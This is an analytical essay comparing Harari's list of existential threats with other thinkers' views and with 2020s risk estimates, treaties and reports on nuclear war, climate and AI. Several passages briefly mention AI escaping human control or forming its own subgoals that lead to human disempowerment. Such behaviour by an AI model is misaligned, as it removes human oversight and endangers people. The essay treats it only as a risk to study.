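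The essay does not discuss nuclear war, climate change or AI, but its argument about loyalty applies to all of them. If Hazony is right, a global authority that demanded real sacrifices would lack the bond that makes people accept them. Harari answers that nationalism already achieved the difficult part by making people loyal to 100 million strangers, and that extending this loyalty to 8 billion is "far less daunting". That seems to understate the difficulty, because the 100 million usually shared a language, a state and schools, and often an enemy, whereas the 8 billion share only the threats Harari lists.

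Harari accepts more of Hazony's argument than this suggests. A One World Trust article, written from the standpoint of campaigners for a democratic world government, quotes him as saying that people who feel no connection with their compatriots have no reason to accept an election result. The article replies that this sense of connection can extend beyond the nation, and says his opposition to global government is not clear-cut.

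Harari and Hazony disagree about what caused Europe's wars. Harari says Europe has already tried a world of separate, friendly national "fortresses", and that it led to war and genocide because each nation wanted more land and security at its neighbours' expense. Hazony blames empires. He says the First World War spread because the British, French and German empires had conflicting global ambitions, and that Hitler wanted to rule the earth, not merely to unite the world's German speakers. Hazony is right about Hitler's aims, but Germany was also a nation-state, and an order of independent nations needs some way to stop a member from seeking an empire.

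Hazony's favourite example, the Westphalia treaties of 1648, suggests how states can share common rules while each keeps its own character, which is what Harari means by globalism. Hazony praises the treaties, which ended the Thirty Years' War and required Catholic and Protestant rulers to tolerate one another's regimes. Harari values the post-1945 rule that strong countries should not conquer weak ones, and Hazony's small nations would depend on it. How much authority such rules should carry remains in dispute. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama said in an interview with Gilman, *Francis Fukuyama*, that the need for international cooperation had never been greater, but that supranational bodies with real power raise difficulties nobody has fully resolved.

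Anatol Lieven, a British writer on international relations, answers Harari more directly. In *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020) he accepts that climate change is a grave danger and that states will have to cooperate, but he thinks national interest is the best motive for action. He argues that many more people will make sacrifices for a nation than for humanity in the abstract. Because they see the nation as a community of the dead, the living and the unborn, they have a reason to care about the climate of 2100. Lieven also argues that climate change threatens the great powers more than they threaten one another, so generals and strategists ought to treat it as a national security issue.

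This is a good reply to Harari's question of what the nationalist answer to climate change could be. It works best for the largest emitters. China produces close to a third of the world's carbon dioxide, so its own cuts noticeably reduce the warming it will suffer. A country that produces 1 per cent cannot save its coast by cutting its own emissions to zero, however much it cares about its unborn citizens. Its national interest gives it a reason to want an agreement, but also an incentive to leave the cuts to others.

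### Deterrence and the long peace

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz was a leading realist. Realists hold that states must look after their own security because no government stands above them. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make this self-help peaceful. Leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with bearable losses, and they often miscalculate, but no leader can overlook the possible loss of whole cities. A state needs only enough warheads to strike back after an attack, so it has no reason to race to match its rival's arsenal. Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make the world safer.

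In his 2024 Cambridge lecture, *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*, Harari replied to realists, who describe the world as a jungle in which the strong prey on the weak. According to a 2024 account of the same title by CSER, the Cambridge centre that hosted him, he called this "a selective view of reality & jungles", since real jungles are full of cooperation. The biological argument is weak, because cooperation in other species tells us little about how states such as Russia behave. His historical argument is better. If the international system made war inescapable, there should always be about as much of it, but some periods have been far more peaceful than others.

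Harari cited military spending as evidence. From the Roman Empire to the British, he said, states spent more than half of their budgets on their armed forces. In the early twenty-first century the world average was about 7 per cent, less than the 10 per cent that went to health care. He added that Russia was again spending about 30 per cent, so the change could be reversed.

The fall in the military share of state budgets is real, but it exaggerates how much the military burden has shrunk, because states used to spend so little on anything else. If an old kingdom spent 8 per cent of national income and gave half of that to its army, the army would cost 4 per cent of national income. A modern state that spends 35 per cent and gives its forces 7 per cent of that devotes about 2.5 per cent to them. In this example, the military share of the budget falls by six-sevenths, but the burden on the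 economy falls by well under half. Much of what Harari presents as the decline of war therefore reflects increased spending on pensions, schools and hospitals. He is still right that war varies, and realists such as Waltz would agree, since they expect it to depend on how power and weapons are distributed.

In the discussion after the lecture, Harari came close to Waltz's position. According to an automatic transcript, he said that without nuclear weapons a third world war would almost surely have broken out in the 1950s or 1960s, and that only the prospect of mutual destruction prevented it. In 2024 he called nuclear weapons "one of the best inventions of humankind", though he added that humanity might still suffer for having created them.

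Harari had also credited the bomb in 2017, but he said then that fear of it led people to build a global community, which kept the peace. Waltz held that the fear alone was enough to keep it. It is hard to tell from the long peace who is right, because nuclear weapons and most of the institutions Harari admires appeared within a few years of each other.

The risk of accidental war is the better argument for Harari's side. Deterrence restrains leaders who weigh the consequences, but it does nothing about a faulty alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to guess that the report was wrong. Hotlines, notice of missile tests and inspections reduce this danger, but they all require the rival's help. Deterrence also offers little guidance on ecological collapse or technological disruption, because threats of retaliation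 have no effect on the atmosphere and might not stop an AI that had escaped human control.

### The record up to late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to eighteen inspections a year on the other's territory. The inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Each side now knows less about what the other is doing, which makes restraint harder to justify in the stag hunt.

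Waltz could reply that both countries have far more warheads than deterrence requires and that the end of the treaty has not led to nuclear war. That is true, but less than a year is a very short test. The history of such treaties is also a problem for Harari. Washington and Moscow signed them while regarding each other as enemies, and relied on inspections rather than trust or a global identity. He is right that neither country could have limited the danger alone, but an agreement between the two governments, which own nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads, did a great deal to limit it.

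On the environment, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best evidence for global rules. Every country has joined it, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-destroying chemicals it covers. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with non-members, and from the early 1990s rich members helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. In terms of the first game, these measures changed the scores so that joining was the better choice. The problem was also easier than climate change. A few companies made most of the chemicals, replacements were being developed, and the United States expected a phase-out to prevent so many skin cancers that it would be worth its cost even if other countries did little.

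The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and has no penalties for missing it. Apart from common reporting and regular reviews, this is close to the 200 governments with 200 strategies that Harari expected to fail. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme estimated in late 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8 degrees of warming this century, compared with 3 to 3.5 degrees when countries adopted the agreement. That is progress, but it is still far from the agreement's goal of staying well below 2 degrees. Some of the progress supports Lieven's view, because it came from cheap solar power, which China developed on a vast scale largely for its own industry and energy security.

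Events soon tested Harari's own example about technology. In November 2018, two months after his interview with Worrall appeared, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos, to protect them from HIV. The US Congress continued to block clinical trials of the technique, a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China tightened its law. The two rivals restrained themselves without a treaty, but He had produced no super-humans, so neither government had a reason to fear falling behind.

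AI is a harder case because the United States and China both expect large economic and military gains from it. Countries can regulate its use on their own territory. China has required providers of public chatbots to follow its content rules since 2023, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers foreign companies that sell there. But a country can't by itself limit how capable AI becomes elsewhere. Since 2022, the United States has tried to slow China's progress by restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy that relies on power instead of trust and gives China another reason to build its own chips.

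International rules on AI remain weak. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI convention for signature in 2024, but it exempts national defence and China has not joined. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was useful but easy to make, since neither wanted to give up that control. Three months later the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. At Keio the following month, Harari said that hope of a global agreement on the risks of AI had "evaporated" since the American election. By late 2026 the United States and China still had no treaty limiting how powerful an AI either could build.

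At Cambridge, Harari had suggested something more modest than a treaty, which was to build "living institutions" that can respond to dangers as they appear. He said nobody can foresee what dangers AI will create, or easily pass the same regulations through every parliament. These institutions would need public trust, and experts and technology as good as the companies have. A nation can start one alone, as Britain did in 2023 with what is now its AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models. Such an institute can find a danger that its government would otherwise have missed, but the government must then decide whether to hold its own companies back while foreign ones continue.

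## Whether the three threats belong on one list

Harari argues that no country can deal with nuclear war, ecological collapse or technological disruption alone. That could be true even if the three threats had little else in common. But he also calls all three existential and wants voters to put them first, which suggests that they are similar in size and kind.

### What the three have in common

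All three threats are man-made, so our species' long record of surviving natural dangers offers little reassurance about them. *Homo sapiens* has lived through roughly 3,000 centuries of asteroids, eruptions and natural diseases. If these had a combined 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species in any one century, it would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of lasting this long, so the natural risk is probably lower. Eighty years with nuclear weapons and a few years with highly capable AI are too short to offer similar reassurance.

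All three threats also cross borders. Smoke from cities burned in a nuclear war would dim the sun over countries that had no part in it, carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, and anyone can copy a published AI model to another continent. The threats can make one another worse, too. Crop failures may start conflicts, governments at war neglect the climate, and commanders who rely on AI may have less time to recognise a false alarm.

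Other people drew up similar lists both before and after Harari. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave civilisation no better than even odds of getting through the century without a serious setback. His worries included nuclear weapons, environmental damage, engineered diseases and intelligent machines. His *On the Future* (2018), which came out within weeks of *21 Lessons*, covers climate change, biotechnology and AI. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess named climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as four great challenges.

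The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock to symbolize how close humanity is to destroying itself, published its 2020 statement the day Harari spoke at Davos. The statement called nuclear war and climate change existential dangers, and information warfare a "threat multiplier" that made both harder to deal with. In January 2026 the Bulletin moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. By then it also listed AI and the misuse of biotechnology as dangers.

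Researchers study similar threats. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (2025), Jehn, Engler and colleagues collected 3,437 documents that mention existential or global catastrophic risk and grouped them by shared references. AI had the most papers, with climate change a close second. Pandemics formed a group of their own, but nuclear war, surprisingly, did not. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, names climate change, environmental damage, nuclear weapons, AI and engineered biology as the threats that human activity has created. Harari therefore didn't invent the selection, but his own contribution was to put job losses, inequality and surveillance under the same heading as human extinction.

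### How unequal the threats may be

The threats differ in kind as well as size. A nuclear war would begin with somebody's decision or mistake and might be over in a day. Ecological collapse is slow and already under way, and technological disruption covers a range of inventions, most of which people want. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* describes a field that treats nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and advanced AI as "a unified class of problems", all unlikely but with enormous consequences. That description fits nuclear war better than climate change, where serious harm is certain and only the extreme outcomes are unlikely.

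Two months after the Davos speech, the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford, published *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known attempt to compare the sizes of such threats. He estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. He gave about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. He put nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each, and all other environmental damage together at the same figure. His estimate for the total risk from all sources was about 1 in 6.

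He rated nuclear war so low because he thought some people in places such as New Zealand would probably survive even a long nuclear winter and could rebuild.

Harari's three threats add up to about 10.3 per cent on Ord's figures, if unaligned AI counts as technological disruption, and climate change and other environmental damage count as ecological collapse. Unaligned AI accounts for 10 of those percentage points. Harari set this scenario aside at Davos as science fiction, so on Ord's figures he left out nearly all the existential risk in his own list.

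Ord's numbers are judgements of how likely each danger is, based on the arguments and evidence. He could not calculate them from past frequencies, as an insurer can with house fires, because there are no past human extinctions to count. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a commentary on the book, quotes his warning that readers should not take the numbers "to be completely objective". He meant them to give the right order of magnitude. Even so, his estimates for AI (1 in 10) and nuclear war (1 in 1,000) are two orders of magnitude apart, so a reader who thinks he overrated AI tenfold would still rank it well above nuclear war.

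The figures are also from 2020. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and scientists now thought extreme warming less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

### The Lancet Commission's seventeen threats

A commission of the medical journal The Lancet published the most thorough recent comparison in October 2026. Its chairs were Christopher Murray, director of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund. The commission examined hundreds of possible threats, using historical evidence and a new risk analysis of 204 countries and territories, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

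The commissioners defined a threat far more broadly than Harari or Ord did. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* defines threats as the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change. For each threat, the commissioners modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100 and measured the difference in disability-adjusted life-years, each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. To make the list, a threat had to account for at least a billion of these years, about twice the toll of COVID-19.

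Seventeen threats passed. Obesity had the largest avoidable loss, at 23.1 billion years, followed by poor education and income inequality. The list also includes smoking, high blood pressure, air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, natural pandemics and conventional war. At the launch in Berlin, Kanem acknowledged that obesity and low schooling sit "surprisingly on the same list as nuclear war" (Anderson, 2026, *Is The World Ending?*).

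For rare disasters, the commissioners multiplied the harm by its probability. They estimated that measures against nuclear conflict could prevent about 133 million deaths by 2100. This is an average over many futures with no nuclear war and a few with a terrible one. A 1 in 10 chance of a war that kills 1.33 billion people produces this average, and so does a 1 in 60 chance of one that kills 8 billion. Only the second war could mean extinction, the difference that matters most to Ord, but the average doesn't distinguish between them. The count also stops in 2100, so if humanity died out in 2095, it would include five years of lost life and leave out the generations that would have followed.

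The commissioners dealt with this by putting nuclear conflict, with the famine that would follow it, and malicious AI in a separate tier at the top of their ranking. They judged that only these two threats had "extinction potential" before 2100. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, explains that they left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because an impact or eruption on that scale is very unlikely this century. They also left out mirror life, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones, because nobody has made any and the risk is too uncertain to quantify.

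Famine is central to their view of nuclear war. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes them as writing that it would reach every region, including those far from the fighting, as food systems failed. They also counted 22 accidents with nuclear weapons and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. They list conventional war separately, with no extinction potential. This distinction is a problem for Sapienship, which merged the two when it replaced the nuclear threat with global war.

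| Threat | Ord's chance of existential catastrophe in a century (2020) | Healthy years the Lancet commissioners think policy could save by 2100 | Extinction potential by 2100, in the commissioners' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 (unaligned AI) | 10.4 billion (malicious AI) | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 9.35 billion | Yes |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1.89 billion | No |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | More than 1 billion | No |

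The climate figure compares warming of about 1.8 degrees with warming of 4.4 degrees. Europa Press reports that it is probably too low, because it covers only direct harms that researchers can already measure, such as extreme heat and air pollution, and omits displacement, drought and effects on mental health. But existing policies point to about 2.8 degrees, not 4.4, so countries may already have avoided some of the loss. Losses would keep growing after 2100 without deep cuts in emissions. Cribb considers climate change a real extinction risk in later centuries, but losses can grow for a long time without causing human extinction.

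The odds behind the AI figure are less reliable than the rest. Anderson traces them to a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 80 subject experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records. The superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. For nuclear war, the corresponding figures were roughly 0.07 and 0.55 per cent. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, whereas Ord's ratio is a hundred to one.

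The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. Its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached it in July of that year. Forecasters who underestimated progress by this much may also have underestimated the danger, though faster progress doesn't necessarily make AI harder to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

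### Two versions of the AI threat

"Malicious AI" is a misleading name for what the commissioners describe, because some of the harm could happen without anyone intending it. Their main example is a person who uses AI to design a biological weapon, and Cribb also quotes them on how people might use AI to bring down governments or wreck financial systems. But they also include loss of control, in which an AI system forms subgoals of its own that lead to "human disempowerment or elimination".

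Harari's Davos speech has almost no overlap with this. A useless class would appear in the commissioners' scheme mainly under income inequality, to which they attribute 13.8 billion avoidable lost years. Digital dictatorship is a real danger, but it hardly appears in the scheme because a measure of health does not count the loss of freedom. Someone who lived ninety healthy years under a dictator who monitored them through a biometric bracelet would add nothing to the total of lost years.

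Since 2023 Harari has moved closer to the commissioners on loss of control, and his 2026 scenario of AI taking over finance resembles one of the routes they describe. Biological weapons are still the largest difference. They give AI a fairly direct way to kill billions of people, because an engineered disease could spread without further help from the AI or its user. Harari's 2017 essay showed that his idea of technological disruption could include them, but he left them out of the Davos speech.

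### The missing pandemics

Harari spoke at Davos on the day the Chinese government locked down Wuhan. Within two months COVID-19, which was not among his three threats, had spread around the world and become the most urgent global problem.

*Homo Deus* suggests why. Harari argued there that medicine was winning against natural epidemics, and that major epidemics would probably endanger humanity in future only if people created them. He kept this view during COVID-19. In a February 2021 essay for the Financial Times, he wrote that science had turned epidemics into a manageable challenge, and that if the virus went on killing millions, it would be because politicians had failed. He called for a global system to monitor and prevent pandemics.

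Leaving out natural pandemics is easy to defend under the strict definition of an existential threat. Ord put their risk at 1 in 10,000, and the commissioners saw no extinction potential in them. But Harari used a broader definition. He counted truck drivers losing their jobs, and a disease that took some 500 million years of healthy life is at least as serious as that. It also crosses borders, and countries that act alone fare worse. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a note by the think tank CSIS on a podcast with the commission's co-chair, calls pandemics, climate and conflicts "the familiar big three" and AI a "wildcard". Compared with that list, Harari's has technology in place of pandemics.

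Engineered pandemics are a more serious omission, because Ord ranked them second only to AI. Rees had bet that a biological attack or accident starting by the end of 2020 would cause a million casualties. Whether he won depends on whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed.

The pandemic was also the closest thing to a test of Harari's belief that a common enemy brings people together. Scientists shared the virus's genome within weeks and developed vaccines in under a year. But governments banned exports of masks, and rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine doses. Harari complained in Time in March 2020 that humanity lacked leaders who could organise a common response. Countries competed even though they all wanted to stop the virus, so one should expect even less cooperation on AI, which many of them want to build.

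### Ranking the threats or studying how they interact

Ord and the Lancet commissioners both start by assessing each danger separately. Jehn and colleagues report that other researchers find this approach too simple. One alternative, common in the study of natural disasters, divides a risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. In a nuclear famine, the hazard is the smoke that blocks the sun. People who depend on imported grain are exposed to it, and they are more vulnerable if their country keeps no reserves. The response might be rationing, which would save lives, or export bans, which would lead to more deaths. The death toll from the same amount of smoke could therefore vary widely. A grain reserve built for one disaster would also help in several others.

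A ranking can also give the wrong answer when one danger makes another more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance of a conventional war between great powers this century, and that such a war could never end the species directly. Suppose also that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 4 per cent in peacetime but 10 per cent if the war happens, because governments stop testing their systems properly. The total risk is then:

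0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%

Preventing the war would lower the total from 5.2 to 4 per cent, so the war is responsible for 1.2 percentage points, even though a table of causes would put all 5.2 per cent under AI.

Ord recognised this and called such dangers "risk factors". He guessed that about a tenth of the century's existential risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight one another. A tenth of his 1 in 6 total is about 1.7 per cent, some seventeen times his figure for nuclear war. This is the best support for Harari's later decision to treat global war as the key to the other threats, even though such a war would probably leave survivors. That argument still depends on war making the other dangers worse, which Connelly doubted for climate change.

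But interactions are hard to study, and the work grows quickly with the length of the list. The number of possible effects of one threat on another rises from six for three threats to 272 for the commissioners' seventeen. The commissioners stressed that their threats were connected but calculated each one separately, and Dockrill notes that adding the results would count some losses more than once. A short list like Harari's at least makes it feasible to examine every connection.

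The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) supports the view that the threats interact. The foundation, a Swedish organisation that campaigns for stronger global governance, released it on 15 December 2025 (Future Earth, *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns*, 2025). In the opening essay, *Forward*, Orback (2026) argues that governments cannot deal with the man-made risks "in isolated silos". Wilfred Wan, who studies weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives an example from June 2025, when Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with drones that had probably been trained with AI. The bombers are part of Russia's nuclear forces, so if Moscow had seen the raid as a Western attempt to disarm it, a conventional attack with new technology might have led to nuclear war.

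The Global Challenges Foundation's report covers five risks: climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. Harari's three threats all appear in some form, though military AI is much narrower than his technological disruption. The report has no chapter on pandemics, and it covers biological weapons under weapons of mass destruction. The foundation includes a risk if it could threaten the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents, so it need not show that any of the five could cause extinction.

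Asteroids are the odd choice, since they are not man-made and Ord put their risk at 1 in a million. They are included partly as an example of cooperation that works. In January 2025 astronomers calculated a 1.3 per cent chance that an asteroid about 60 metres across would hit the Earth in 2032. An impact could have devastated areas up to 80 kilometres away. Because the probability exceeded an agreed threshold of 1 per cent, the UN notified every member state, and observatories around the world tracked the asteroid until they could practically rule out an impact. The foundation's staff point out that no comparable procedure exists for a collapse of the Atlantic current system that warms northern Europe, which they consider far more likely.
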